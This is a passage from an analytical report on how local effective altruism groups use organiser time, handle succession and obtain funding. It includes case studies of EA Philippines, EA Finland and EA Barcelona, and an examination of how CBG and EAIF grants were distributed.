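| One-to-one conversations afterwards | none | 18 hours |
| **Total organiser time** | **90 hours** | **90 hours** |
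| People reached | 96 newcomers | 16 participants, of whom 12 finish |
| Share who become committed | 1% of newcomers | 25% of those who finish |
| **Committed members gained** | **about 1** | **3** |
| Organiser hours for each one | about 90 | 30 |

Some of these assumptions are based on evidence. Each talk draws 20 people, including four who have attended before, as EA Philippines' events did on average in 2019. The course loses a quarter of its participants, a higher share than EA Hungary's first course lost. It has two groups of eight, and each weekly session takes an hour to lead and an hour and a half to prepare, which might be how long preparation takes someone reading the texts for the first time. The other time estimates are guesses.

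The result depends on the two shares in the table. The 25% is the lowest share EA Karvonia would accept without calling its plan a failure, so a real course could easily do worse. If only one of the 12 finishers became committed, the course would do no better than the talks. The talks would match the course if about 3% of newcomers became committed, but that seems optimistic because most of them will come only once.

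The course also has an advantage because an organiser talks to everyone who finishes. If organisers spent 15 hours after the talks on conversations with the ten keenest people, and this produced one more committed member, the organising time per committed member would fall from about 90 hours to about 53. Much of the benefit of a course may therefore come from individual attention, which a group could add to its talks without writing a syllabus.

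A course needs applicants, though, and a new group may not know 16 people to invite. EA Karvonia could hold one talk, which would take about 15 hours of work, two weeks before applications close and hand out application forms at the end.

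## Volunteer time, management skill and replacing organisers

The eight-week course in that comparison would take EA Karvonia's organisers 90 hours. In 2020 the median group had about 20 hours a month in total, and the median organiser gave 10. At that rate, a typical group would need four and a half months to do the work for one such course, if it did nothing else. The 2020 figures are organisers' own estimates from a year of lockdowns.

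### A month of 20 hours

Suppose two volunteers have ten hours each in March. They are halfway through a course with one discussion group of up to eight people, and they also want to hold a public talk.

| Task | Hours | Hours left |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour planning meeting for two people | 2 | 18 |
| Newsletter, messages and accounts | 3 | 15 |
| Leading four weekly course sessions | 13 | 2 |
| One evening talk | 15 | 13 short |

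The two administrative figures are guesses. The course figure comes from *Facilitating Virtual Programs*, a guide for people who lead online EA courses, which estimates 2.5 to 4 hours a week for each discussion group. This includes one to three hours of preparation, depending on how well the facilitator knows the texts. The figure for the talk is the 15 hours assumed for EA Karvonia, which includes publicity and finding a speaker.

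If the volunteers skip the talk, they have two hours left, which is enough to arrange and hold one career conversation. A facilitator who is new to the texts could easily spend those two hours preparing. If the volunteers hold the talk as well, they need 33 hours in total. They might manage that once, but probably not every month alongside jobs or exams.

*Should you organise your own introductory EA program* recommends that groups run their own course only if they have at least five hours a week for it. That is about 22 hours a month, slightly more than the median group had in total. Groups with less time can share the work with an experienced organiser or leave most of it to the movement's online programmes. The online programmes are less useful to a group that wants to teach beginners in Polish or Portuguese, because programme facilitators have to communicate well in English.

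In 2017, organisers most often named recruitment as their groups' biggest challenge, closely followed by lack of time. In 2019 they gave similar reasons for thinking their groups might end. Lack of time came first in 2020, but that question was about obstacles to helping members learn and act, so the change doesn't prove that organisers had become busier. Lack of time is also hard to separate from recruitment, because when a group can't recruit helpers, the same few people have to do all the work.

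LEAN and Rethink Priorities reported that, in the 2017 data, groups whose organisers worked more hours had more committed members. But this may be partly because organisers put more time into groups that are already doing well.

### Whether groups outlast their organisers

In 2019, LEAN and Rethink Priorities asked organisers how likely their group was to keep going after they left. About 58% thought it more likely than not, and about 12% thought their group was almost certain to end. The median estimate of the chance of continuing was 41–50% for city groups and 61–70% for university groups.

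That difference is surprising, because student organisers usually leave within about three years. University groups may find successors more easily because new students arrive every autumn, or students may just be more optimistic. If the difference is real, it matters most in places like continental Europe, where city groups far outnumber university groups.

The most common reason organisers gave for expecting their group to end was that they hadn't found anyone both motivated and suitable to take over, which is a different problem from being too busy to look. The next most common reason was that the group was too small, and a few groups consisted only of the organiser. Some larger groups worried that all their leaders would graduate at the same time.

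These answers are forecasts, and nobody has published a check of which groups actually closed. The few records of closures look less alarming. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's December 2022 census, 309 groups were active and 28 described themselves as inactive. Half of the inactive groups had only just started, which leaves 14 that had stopped. Researchers who compared earlier surveys also saw little sign that many groups disappeared each year.

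Both sources probably miss some closures, but records can also mark active groups as inactive. In 2021, the movement's public list of groups still showed EA Finland as inactive, although it had a dozen volunteers with named roles.

A group that aims to move people into important jobs may also lose its organisers because it succeeds. Two of EA Philippines' founders went on to start other organisations, Kate Lupango in animal welfare and Brian Tan in AI safety. *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*, Antonio's study for CEA, found that promising successors often prefer to start an AI safety group or work directly on a problem. Antonio accepted that this might do more good overall. Even so, the original group has to keep finding new organisers.

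### Management skills

Most organisers know more about effective altruism than about running an organisation. In 2020 nearly all of them said they understood EA's main principles, but about a fifth said they lacked understanding or experience of community building. Almost half were 25 or younger, so many had probably never managed anyone.

Delegating is especially hard with volunteers. LEAN interviewed 31 organisers and found that many didn't want to pressure people they weren't paying. Some volunteers offered to help and then dropped out or didn't do what they had promised. One organiser described meetings where everyone agreed on a plan, but nothing had happened a week or two later because nobody was clearly responsible for it.

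Groups short of volunteer time could save some of it by planning better. In 2021, eight volunteers in Finland spent about 400 hours building a website about effective giving. That is as much time as the median group had in 20 months. They could have reused graphics and charity listings from similar sites in other countries, but wanted to make their own. The volunteers learned to work as a team and were proud to finish something, but an experienced manager would probably have suggested a simpler version first.

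Paid organisers can lack management skills too. Brennan and Anthony, who ran EA Barcelona on a grant, wrote that they had concentrated on events and spent too little time developing relationships with funders, finding other sources of income and building up savings. When their funder decided not to renew the grant, they had little time to find an alternative. Better budgeting would have given them longer to look, though it might not have saved their jobs.

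Organisers also have to deal with conflicts between members. Of the 113 who answered a question about this in 2020, 28 reported at least one in the previous year. About two-thirds of those who had faced a conflict or another difficult situation said they had handled it without needing outside help. Most of the problems may have been minor, or organisers may have been too inexperienced to know when they needed advice.

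A volunteer running a group alone can't learn these skills as people do in an ordinary first job, from a manager and from colleagues who have made the same mistakes. In 2020 the median organiser knew only five others they would be happy to ask for advice, and 37% had no personal network at EA organisations. Some of the people LEAN approached worried that their group was too small or unsuccessful to count, and a few declined to be interviewed because they were uncomfortable discussing its progress.

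One Finnish organiser was afraid to contact CEA, assuming its staff were too busy to talk about "some random national group". The organiser spoke to CEA in September 2021, after a mentoring charity with no mentor available suggested it. By then the Helsinki student group had been running again for three years.

### The Philippines after a resignation

EA Philippines had to replace its leaders while it was short of money. In August 2023 the EA Infrastructure Fund told the group not to expect another full grant. The board advertised publicly for new leaders, who would then have to raise money for their own salaries. In December it appointed Mark Romero as full-time executive director, with Sam Ackary and Zian Bonoan working half time under him.

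Romero, the director from Canada, resigned in January 2024. EA Philippines explained in its progress report that the board decided against a second search because it would take time and the first had drawn few applicants. The board asked Ackary and Bonoan to become joint directors but kept them at half time, which left the group with the equivalent of one full-time worker instead of two. In its appeal for funds, EA Philippines said the new directors were also seeking hourly pay 40% lower than previous staff had received.

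Ackary and Bonoan had to rethink the strategy and rewrite the funding proposals. EA Philippines estimates that the change of leaders delayed its plans by three to four months. But the directors were also busy raising money from January to May, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the resignation caused.

With so little staff time, the group prioritised the introductory course over a wider range of volunteer work. The course attracted 34 people in August and September 2024, slightly above the target of 30. The group also held ten community events over the year, with an average attendance of 13, according to a summary by EA Philippines.

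Growth still levelled off. The directors came to think this was partly because they had originally concentrated on a few core members. They also found it harder to interest new people after the pandemic and the collapse of FTX. Cutting back on volunteer work may have worsened the staff shortage, because volunteers could have taken over some of the directors' tasks.

The directors' workload eased somewhat in November 2024, when they hired Sunta Cadiz for about a third of a full-time post. Cadiz took over less central tasks, and the directors used the change to decide which activities mattered most. Cadiz's pay from December to March was only about $1,900. By the spring, the group was planning a more advanced course, a workshop for organisers and its first national summit.

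By that point, time seems to have limited the group more than money did. It had raised about $53,500, more than the $43,000 it had asked for, and still had roughly half of it in April 2025. Spending a few thousand dollars on help in the summer of 2024 would probably have been worth it, although keeping a reserve made sense after losing a grant, and delays in receiving the money may have ruled out hiring much sooner.

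The directors now want the equivalent of 2 to 2.5 full-time staff, including one person working full time. That is about what the board had planned before Romero left. The board also intends to lead fundraising, which would give the directors more time for members.

### Finland's volunteers

EA Finland has existed officially since 2013, but its first organisers became busy with jobs and studies, and its formal activities stopped. In 2018 Onni, a first-year computer science student who had never organised anything before, revived the student group in Helsinki because nobody else at a meeting was willing to.

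For two years Onni did almost everything himself. He felt he couldn't ask volunteers to do things, and when he did ask, they didn't always follow through. He also thought organisers needed to know a lot about EA, which ruled out most of the people who might have helped. But he chose an activity he could keep up alone, a discussion on the first Thursday of every month. About ten people came, and he often thought of the questions on the tram on the way.

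More people began to help during the pandemic, when the group held weekly online co-working sessions. Those who kept coming began to see themselves as organisers. About eight others were soon helping regularly, though they wrote little down, and anyone who missed a session could easily lose track of what was going on.

In spring 2021, 34 people completed the group's first introductory course. Another member, Ada, worried that the group was growing too fast for its informal way of working and organised a planning day. Twelve people, four of whom had just finished the course, then took charge of separate areas, such as the course or the website. Still, no one had enough time to oversee everything, because the new coordinator was about to study in Germany and Onni, who had agreed to help, was writing his master's thesis.

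The limits of volunteer work became obvious when eight of about 20 active organisers took an AI safety course in early 2022. The course took each of them five to seven hours a week, and the group got much less done. That May the group used a grant to hire four part-time staff, equivalent to two full-time employees. By early 2023 they were supporting about 40 volunteers, most of whom helped every week.

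The staff ran the introductory course, while volunteers led the discussions. They also supported groups in other Finnish cities and started a career advice service. Ada trained volunteers to give the advice and wrote down how the service worked, so that it could continue if the money ran out. But the grant created extra work for the board, which had to handle new legal duties. Finnish rules barred employees from joining the board.

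Finland had about twice as much paid time as the Philippines after Romero left, but its volunteers probably mattered more than the extra paid time. Finland already had about 20 active organisers when it hired staff, so each paid hour could make many volunteer hours more useful. The Philippine directors had to do more of the work themselves.

The Finnish group had some advantages that other groups can't easily copy. Many early organisers were already Onni's friends, and the pandemic cancelled the hobbies that had kept others busy. The group also applied for money in early 2022, when funding was unusually plentiful. Its experience still suggests that groups should build a team of volunteers before they hire, and use paid staff to keep the volunteers organised.

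### What can help

Antonio recommends that student organisers start looking for successors 12 to 18 months before they leave, hand over one task at a time and spend their last term only giving advice. He thinks working alongside the successor matters more than perfecting the committee's structure. He bases this advice on interviews and conversations with organisers, and has only moderate confidence in it.

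Starting early to look for a successor gives an organiser more time to find a suitable one, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. An organiser with ten hours a month could spend one of them talking to a promising member. That would allow 18 conversations over a year and a half, but leave only nine hours a month for everything else.

Organisers also have to give up control when they hand over a group. In *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, the founder of a vegan student group describes keeping unsuitable candidates too long and then trying to direct what the new leaders did. The founder later handed over an EA group much more smoothly, after recruiting more widely and trusting the successors to lead.

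A long handover suits students, who know when they will graduate, but not a group whose director resigns after a month or whose city organiser suddenly gets a job abroad. Groups can prepare for sudden departures by writing down their routine tasks, contacts and passwords, and by making sure a second person can use them. The Centre for Effective Altruism regards incomplete handovers as a common problem in university groups and paid for Antonio's study, which also produced handover templates. Filling in a template takes little time, but the group still has to find someone who wants the job.

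Running fewer programmes is the quickest way to save time. Onni kept the Helsinki group going for two years with a monthly discussion that needed very little preparation. Brennan and Anthony planned something similar for the Barcelona group when it returned to being run by volunteers in 2026: weekly announcements, co-working and socials, with talks or book clubs only if enough people offered to help. But a group with few activities may attract few newcomers, and therefore few future organisers. A small group should probably keep one regular meeting and one course a year, because a third of the people who took on new roles in Finland came from its course.

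Coaching was organisers' most common suggestion for new kinds of support in 2019, and mentoring topped the list in 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) offers new and established groups a one-hour opening session, three one-hour calls with an experienced organiser and up to four one-hour workshops, according to its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*. That takes four to eight hours, or up to two-fifths of the time a typical group has in a month. CEA doesn't pay organisers for this time, and it advises those who may not be able to fit in an introductory course to skip the programme. As a result, the groups with the least time are the least likely to get coaching.

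In late 2025 the programme supported 119 groups in 45 countries. The CEA staff member who runs it thinks organisers usually have plenty of ideas and energy but lack confidence that their approach is reasonable. One group was planning to close after a poor first course. With a mentor's help, it focused on conversations with its keenest members, and by the end of the year it had doubled its core team.

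A former participant who tried to score the benefits of having a mentor rated accountability highest, ahead of advice on strategy. An organiser interviewed by LEAN had asked to be told off occasionally. This makes sense for people without a boss, and a regular call may help them even if the mentor knows little about their country.

There is still little evidence that coaching works. These success stories come from CEA and from satisfied participants, and CEA was using them to attract applicants. Nobody seems to have compared coached groups with similar uncoached groups. But coaching is cheap and organisers want it, so it is probably worth trying for any group that has the time.

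### CEA stops coaching its grantees

In March 2026 CEA announced that it was ending most of its non-financial support for the groups in its Community Building Grants programme. It would keep funding them, but it had stopped its regular check-ins and would not continue their retreats in the same form. Most of the 11 groups funded that year were outside English-speaking countries, including the national groups of France, Germany, Norway and Sweden.

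The Centre for Effective Altruism wanted to concentrate on programmes that it could expand. It had expanded its regional conferences using a standard model that organisers can repeat in different cities. It tried to write a similar guide for professional groups but couldn't, because the best groups worked in different ways and their results depended heavily on who led them. It had also concluded that the large majority of the programme's impact came from grants and that support took up too much of a small team's time.

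The experience of Finland and the Philippines is consistent with leaders being important, as is the 2020 survey. In the survey, the share of highly engaged members was about 20 percentage points higher in groups whose organisers were most deeply involved in EA than in groups whose organisers were least involved. This may be because committed organisers attract committed members, or because they choose to work where such members already exist.

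If a group depends heavily on its leader, helping leaders improve and stay in the job should be especially valuable. A commenter called pete suspected that CEA was undervaluing support because its effects are hard to measure. In pete's experience, the most successful leaders encouraged their members and held them to their promises, though neither could be done on a large scale. CEA's leaders might also need someone to encourage them and hold them to their promises.

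CEA accepted some of this. It expected the change to make good organisers harder to recruit and keep, though it didn't know by how much. It also expected grantees to understand its funding decisions less well, which could leave good ideas unfunded. It said some grantees had asked for more guidance rather than less.

The decision is easier to defend for coaching than for retreats. These groups have paid, fairly experienced staff, who probably need a mentor less than volunteers in new groups do. Volunteers can also still apply for CEA's other programme. Friendships with other organisers are harder to replace. Most of the successful organisers LEAN interviewed traced their progress to an important contact, such as someone they met at a conference or retreat. Other people are planning a broader event to replace the grantees' retreat.

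Grantees took over the group calls and online discussions. *New: EA Community Builder Coordination Channels* (Jentzen, 2026) invited people with funded posts of at least two days a week to a private channel and a first call in April. Similar schemes have had mixed results. LEAN and Rethink Priorities noted in 2019 that organisers had tried group calls and peer mentoring several times, and thought calls were more likely to continue if a central body arranged them. The grantees now arranging the calls also have their own groups to run.

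## Getting paid organisers through international grants

The 11 groups that lost CEA's coaching in 2026 kept their organisers' salaries, but few other groups have paid organisers. These salaries have come mainly from Community Building Grants (CBG) and the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF). Both have changed their rules so often that an organiser's chances of funding have depended a good deal on when they applied.

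### Who could apply, and when

CEA opened CBG in early 2018 and spent $688,875 on it that year, paying part-time and full-time staff at city, national and university groups. In early 2019 it gave organisers less than three weeks to apply for a second round. It announced a budget of $150,000 but granted $463,000, later explaining that the lower figure excluded renewals. The announcement may have discouraged some groups from applying. From October 2019 organisers could apply at any time, although CEA expected to spend only $50,000 to $100,000 on new grants before the end of the year.

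In August 2020 CEA closed CBG to new applicants to assess and improve the programme. Organisers could still register their interest, and CEA funded a few urgent cases. In 2021, when it was funding 16 groups, CEA restricted CBG to a short list of places and universities. It chose the places mainly by how many highly engaged members already lived there. India was the only one it chose for its potential. Organisers elsewhere could apply to EAIF, which had not paid local organisers before.

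One reader objected that places with large communities presumably had capable organisers already, and saw no reason to think Warsaw had less potential than Prague or Stockholm. CEA's staff agreed about the potential, but about half of the places on the list had no paid organiser despite having many engaged members, and CEA wanted to deal with those first. This was a sensible first step, but it favoured places that were already doing well. If paid organisers help to produce engaged members, a city without one will find it hard to get enough engaged members to qualify for one.

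CBG has since become smaller. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report* (2025) counts 13 city and national organisers supported in the year to June 2025. (Effective Ventures is the charity that CEA belongs to.) The Centre for Effective Altruism lists these 11 groups for 2026:

| Region | Groups |
|---|---|
| Continental Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
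| United States | New York City, Washington DC |
| Elsewhere | EA Australia, EA Israel, AI Safety India |

India is the only low- or middle-income country on the list, and its group works on AI safety rather than EA in general. No groups from Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia are included. The Czech group, which had almost a tenth of the programme's funded staff in 2019, is no longer on the list.

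### A new decision-maker, eventually

EA Funds is due to take over CBG decisions during 2026. To ease the handover, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) moved all 2026 evaluations to the start of the year. The next head of EAIF will probably run both programmes, but their money will stay separate because Coefficient Giving pays for CBG. CEA didn't expect to raise the standard for existing groups, and new groups still can't apply. It hoped to settle the long-term arrangements, possibly including a new name for the programme, in late 2026 or early 2027.

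EA Funds began looking for that head in April 2026, with applications due by the 22nd. The vacancy was still open in the summer, when the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Head for the EA Infrastructure Fund* (2026) listed a deadline of 10 August and a package of $157,435 in the United States. CEA doesn't seem to have announced an appointment or any further decision about CBG.

The delay may not matter much to the 11 groups until their next renewal. It matters more to groups that depend on EAIF, which CEA described as being in "maintenance mode" until it had a full-time leader. The director of EA Funds acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long for decisions. EA Funds' *July to December 2025* (2026) also records a pause in all grantmaking for June and July 2025. An organiser whose salary ran out that summer could have gone unpaid however good their group was.

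Putting one person in charge of both programmes also renews a concern from 2019, when one community member pointed out that CBG was almost the only official source of money for local groups. A rejection could therefore also put off private donors, who might assume that several experts had examined the group and judged it not good enough. The programme's lead replied that he consulted colleagues and outside advisers, and that CEA's executive director had a say in the final decisions. He estimated that he had done about 70% of the decision-making himself, and that people outside CEA had done about 5%.

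One argument for having few funders is that if ten consider a harmful project, the most optimistic may pay for it even though the other nine were right to refuse. This is a good reason for caution about a group that wants to lobby a government, but a weaker one for a group that wants to run a reading course in Bucharest.

### How much money there is

EAIF made 40 grants totalling $1.4 million in 2024, of which EA groups received $375,700, or 26%, according to Besceli (2025), one of the fund's two managers, who ran CBG until 2021. The rest went to research, content, services for the movement and other projects. At the wages AI Safety Hungary advertised, the groups' entire share would have paid for 7 to 15 full-time organisers worldwide.

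The total for 2025 was much higher. Late in the year, Besceli reported 34 grants worth $2.4 million and expected the total to reach $2.8 million. He said the breakdown was similar to the year before, which would mean about $700,000 for groups. But EAIF had $1.3 million left and would have to raise $1.9 million to spend the same amount in 2026.

These sums fit a guess that an organiser made off the top of his head when commenting on EA Barcelona's story. He thought that fewer than 50 people in the world earned their living mainly from general EA community building, and that perhaps fewer than 30 had done so for more than two years. Even if he was out by half, very few people do this work for a living.

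Small grants are easier to get but rarely cover anyone's living costs. CEA's Group Support Grants cover basic expenses and are open to EA groups of any type, size or location. CEA thinks too few groups have applied for them (*Group Support Grants are back*, 2025). In 2019, CEA gave out about $83,000 in grants of this sort, of which 53% went to the United States, 21% to Europe and 20% to Asia. Asia did much better than it had under CBG. BlueDot Impact's grant to AI Safety Poland was similarly small, at $4,800.

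AI safety organisers can also apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds opened in August 2026 when it closed the Long-Term Future Fund. The older fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017. "Transformative" here means powerful enough to change society profoundly. The new fund supports field-building as well as research and policy, and accepts applications from individuals and organisations. Most of its grants will be below $150,000. It is meant for new projects, so it might pay someone to start a group in Jakarta, but that person would probably need another funder by the third year. The fund began with only about $1 million, and its staff have warned that replies will be slow at first.

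### Did the money stay close to home?

In late 2019 an anonymous critic added up the grants from CBG and two other programmes, one of which later became EAIF. About 85% of the money for community building had gone to European projects, and just over half to people or projects with close ties to Oxford, Cambridge or London. The critic had applied unsuccessfully to at least one of them and stood to gain if the programmes changed.

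Some of the critic's choices made the money look more concentrated than it was. The critic counted a grant for an Oxford graduate to study at Harvard as Oxford money, for instance, and included many grants that were for research rather than groups. The CBG figures are more useful because each grant was for a particular place. CEA hadn't published what each group received, so the critic counted funded staff instead.

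| | Share of groups, 2019 | Share of CBG-funded staff, 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including the UK | 50% | 89.5% |
| US and Canada | 27% | 9.6% |
| Australia and New Zealand | 9% | 0.8% |
| Asia, Africa and Latin America | 14% | 0% |

Geneva alone had more funded staff than all groups outside Europe combined. The distribution of funding also did not match where members lived. In the movement's 2018 survey, 36% of respondents lived in the United States, more than twice as many as in Britain.

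European groups were larger and more active than average, so a fair share for them would have been more than half. A researcher on the 2019 survey of groups pointed out that European groups accounted for 62% of the people who had engaged with a group and 57% of the highly engaged members. This explains some of the gap, but their 89.5% share was still well above 62%.

CEA's managing director replied that 80% of CBG applications from Britain had succeeded, compared with 60% from the rest of Europe, 50% from the Bay Area, 80% from the rest of the United States and 65–70% from the rest of the world. CEA therefore did not reject distant groups more often than continental European ones, and these figures do not show that its assessors were prejudiced against applicants from far away.

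But CEA gave percentages without the number of applications. A 67% success rate could mean two successes out of three, and it would have been 33% if one of those two had been rejected. In the figure for the rest of the world, CEA also counted as a success one group that it had passed on to another funder. Since the critic found no CBG-funded staff in Asia, Africa or Latin America, most of the other successes were probably in places like Australia and Canada.

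The rates also leave out everyone who never applied. CEA announced the first round in one post on the EA Forum and one in a Facebook group for organisers. If only the best group in Africa heard about it, while average groups in Europe did too, equal success rates would mean that the African group had faced a higher bar. Distant groups could equally have sent in weaker applications and faced a lower bar. Nobody can tell without knowing how good the applications were. The rates also don't show how much each group got, and European groups usually asked for more, often to pay several people.

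CEA didn't know why so many more applications came from Europe. The programme's lead thought his own encouragement had produced fewer than five of them. The managing director admitted that CEA had put too little work into building networks outside Britain and the Bay Area and had missed useful projects as a result. The critic was probably right that the money was too concentrated, but most of the problem seems to have arisen before the application stage.

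### Whom funders trust

About half of the CBG applicants had spoken to the programme's lead for at least ten minutes before they applied. CEA accepted 70% of these applicants and 50% of those he hadn't met. The difference might be due to favouritism, but applicants who had talked to him may also have better understood what the programme was for, or people with good plans may have been more likely to arrange a call. CEA replaced the full application with a short initial form so that more people would speak to him.

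One commenter defended relying on personal contacts, arguing that running a community means working with people, so a funder can learn a lot about how well an organiser would do it by meeting them. A bad organiser can damage the whole movement's reputation, and a reference from someone the funder trusts is a quick way to avoid that. Funders also have little other evidence about a new group. The number of members is a poor measure, since five dedicated people may achieve more than 50 casual ones.

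The critic accepted the last point for beginners but replied that established groups have a record to examine, and that those outside Europe still received little funding. Another commenter compared grants to venture capital, where investors also rely on people they know, and suggested that a good organiser should be able to reach a funder through networking. But a group for people in Manila can't move to be near its funders, as a start-up can by moving to San Francisco, and its organiser may not get a visa for the conference where the funders are.

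Personal references help funders make better decisions, but relying on them does harm when every funder knows the same people. A grantmaker in Nairobi or São Paulo who also relied on personal contacts would at least have different ones. CEA said in 2019 that it would announce funding rounds more widely and look for fund managers in more places.

### Romania's two rejections

The person who founded Romania's first EA group in 2020 later applied twice to EAIF for a full-time salary, first to do general community building and then to recruit professionals in the technology industry. EAIF rejected both applications with little or no feedback. When the organiser asked around for reasons, people wanted to know what Romania's comparative advantage was. A fund manager said the country was "not exactly a hub", so a project there would have to be creative to justify the money.

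The organiser complained about secrecy, arguing that a fund that treats some countries as low priorities should publish which ones and why, so that founders know their chances before they put in months of unpaid work. The organiser did not claim that EAIF had refused because of the country, and accepted that someone else with a better plan might have succeeded. Several Romanians suspected prejudice against their country. The organiser didn't share that conclusion, but pointed out that applicants can't tell prejudice from a reasoned priority if they never see the reasons.

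One commenter who had once looked into how the movement ranks countries suspected that it did so fairly intuitively, probably based on a country's size and influence, its supply of talented people and whether good material existed in its language. Another guessed that funders looked mostly at elite universities and the size of the existing community. This second guess is close to the rule CEA published for CBG in 2021, so funders can state a geographic priority openly without much harm.

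A public ranking might put off an excellent founder in a low-ranked country, and it would go out of date. EAIF could avoid this by publishing how many applications it receives and accepts from each country. A Romanian reader could then see whether anyone from a similar country had succeeded, without EAIF having to rank Romania below Sweden. Besceli's breakdown for 2024 sorts grants by type of project and doesn't mention countries.

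### EA Barcelona loses its grant

EAIF paid for less than 1.2 FTE of staff time at EA Barcelona from May 2023 to December 2025. By Brennan and Anthony's count, the group's active membership grew from about 20 to about 50 over the last two years of that period.

By 2025 the organisers were also doing much of the work of a national group. They advised EA Madrid and the new university group, helped AI Safety Barcelona become a registered association, and co-organised Spain's first national EA retreat, for 22 people. They planned to found a national organisation, EA Spain, in 2026.

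In late October 2025 EAIF told the organisers that the group no longer met its standard and advised them not to apply for 2026. It gave no concrete reasons. It also cut the budget for September to December, although the organisers had already worked part of that period. They spent nearly a month negotiating a smaller grant to finish the work they had promised. Brennan and Anthony don't believe EAIF meant to cause this, and think it happened because the fund processed a new application in the middle of an existing grant.

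They wrote a proposal for EA Spain and applied to Meta Charity Funders, which turned them down. They also approached Coefficient Giving and CEA, looked into crowdfunding on Manifund and contacted potential individual donors. None of this had produced a stable income by early January 2026. By then, Brennan had lived on one-year grants for almost three years, waiting one to three months to hear about each renewal. Anthony Lara had taken the job in March 2025 hoping for more stable work. They decided that several more months of searching would be too risky and began handing the group over to volunteers.

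EAIF has not explained its decision publicly, so outsiders can only guess whether it was right. A net gain of eight highly engaged members in two years is slow growth for a group with paid organisers. The donations and trial pledges that members reported in 2025 came to about €7,000–10,000, much less than a salary. But one member had joined the British government's AI Security Institute, and another had become a research analyst at the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat. If the group was responsible for even one or two such career moves, funding it may have been worth the money. The analyst credits EA Barcelona with planting the idea, but she was already interested in the field.

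Lara returned to the subject in March 2026 in *Running a professional engine on hobbyist fuel*. During a friendly call about the group's report, the evaluator had mentioned that their way of assessing community-building grants probably wasn't right. Lara respected the honesty but found it hard to accept that the group had spent months trying to meet a standard the evaluator doubted. He had also asked the funder what would make the work stronger, but the answer was too vague to act on.

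Lara argues that funders may be choosing groups whose results are easy to count over those that do the most good. He gives the example of an exchange student who attended events for one semester, went home and later persuaded an employer to give €12,000 to effective charities. Such things happen, and a report on attendance would miss them, but the organiser of a group that achieved nothing could make the same argument. When a community member asked whether EA Barcelona could estimate what difference its work made, Lara had no clear answer. EA Netherlands got a partial answer by paying outsiders to interview its members, which is easier for a group with a larger budget.

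Little news has come from Barcelona since. One of the student group's leaders was applying for money to run AI Safety Barcelona in 2026. Lara's essay is mostly about the past, and neither organiser seems to have published anything on how the volunteers are doing.

### The cuts of 2023

EAIF had also stopped funding national groups in Poland, the Philippines and New Zealand in late 2023, when money was short after FTX's collapse the year before. According to Ackary of EA Philippines, EAIF said it could no longer afford projects it would have funded in the past. It didn't examine the group's work in depth, because it didn't expect to offer another grant even if the results were good. This was hard on the organisers, but it saved time and let them know that the decision wasn't a judgement of their work.

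Groups in rich, English-speaking countries could lose their grants too, as Effective Altruism New Zealand did. Its main project helps New Zealanders give to effective charities and claim tax relief, and EAIF had paid the project's manager for two years. The group explained in *Effective Giving in New Zealand* that this work was now outside EAIF's scope and that its money would last until October 2024. EAIF still spent $134,488 on effective giving in 2024, so the boundary can't have been entirely strict.

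| | Told by EAIF | Reason given | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Philippines | August 2023 | EAIF was short of money | Private grants and lower pay |
| EA New Zealand | Date not published | Its giving project was out of scope | $50,000 from two private donors |
| EA Barcelona | Late October 2025 | Below the standard, without details | Volunteers from 2026 |

EA Poland, the third group whose funding was cut in 2023, found other funders for its translated programmes. Brennan and Anthony had about two months' notice, with Christmas at the end. They talked to organisers in all three countries and concluded that each group had received more notice than that. The New Zealand group may have had most of a year.

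Extra months help a group only if it has donors to ask. Two members of the Meta Charity Funders circle gave EA New Zealand $25,000 each, one of them after talking to its manager. Effective Altruism New Zealand's Manifund account shows that a public appeal for running costs brought in eight gifts totalling $1,531. The group could also make an unusually simple case to donors, since it moved about NZ$1 million a year to charities on a total budget of around NZ$60,000. Much of that money would have gone to good charities anyway, and by the group's most cautious estimate only about a quarter of what it had raised since 2016 was additional. Donors can still check that figure, and EA Barcelona had no comparable figure to offer.

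Barcelona's cut also needs a different explanation from the earlier ones. In 2025 EAIF was on course to give away twice as much as in 2024, so a general shortage of money can't fully explain the cut. But it was spending faster than it was raising money, and its managers may have been thinking about the following year.

### Do funders now prefer poorer countries?

After their search, Brennan and Anthony believed that funders were turning towards groups in low- and middle-income countries. That would make funding easier to get in Indonesia and harder to get in Spain, but there isn't much evidence for it. They don't name a funder who told them so, and they had not heard it from EAIF.

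Of the 11 CBG groups in 2026, ten are in rich countries. New groups can't currently apply, so this reflects past choices more than present ones. Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants for career programmes are better evidence of current choices because they were new, and the most common kind went to groups in six countries, none of them poor. Meta Charity Funders, which refused Barcelona, had earlier helped the Philippines and New Zealand. EAIF doesn't publish its totals by country, so outsiders can't tell how its funding is distributed.

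Lower salaries give poorer countries one clear advantage. A funder choosing between two equally good groups could pay two or three organisers in Manila for the price of one in Barcelona. Some funders may well think this way without having a policy about it.

The figures fit better with a shift towards careers and AI safety. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's budget for career and effective-giving programmes rose from about $10 million a year to about $30 million in 2026. Its $50 million for Kairos was for AI safety groups at universities. By comparison, EAIF gives general EA groups only a few hundred thousand dollars. Brennan and Anthony half suspected this shift. They noticed that many groups that had won funders back ran structured courses which led people into particular organisations. Much of their own time had gone into talks, socials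 and co-working days, which are harder to present as a route into particular organisations.

Organisers in poorer countries would be unwise to count on any new preference for them. A reader of Lara's essay had seen several get into difficulty after large organisations with no staff in their region kept sending people to them for career advice. The organisers gave this advice unpaid and took the requests as a sign that a grant would follow, but sometimes no grant was available. Lara replied that he had experienced some version of this in Spain.

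## Raising money locally and being able to receive it

Organisers who lose an international grant usually turn to their own members, but few groups have many members who can give much. Many members are students, and the median group in 2019 had only two people who had taken the 10% pledge. Someone who earns $30,000 a year and keeps that pledge gives $3,000 a year. In late 2025, EA Poland's director, Szulc, estimated the full cost of one post at about $3,000 a month. To fund that post for a year, twelve such pledgers would have to give the group their entire pledged donations.

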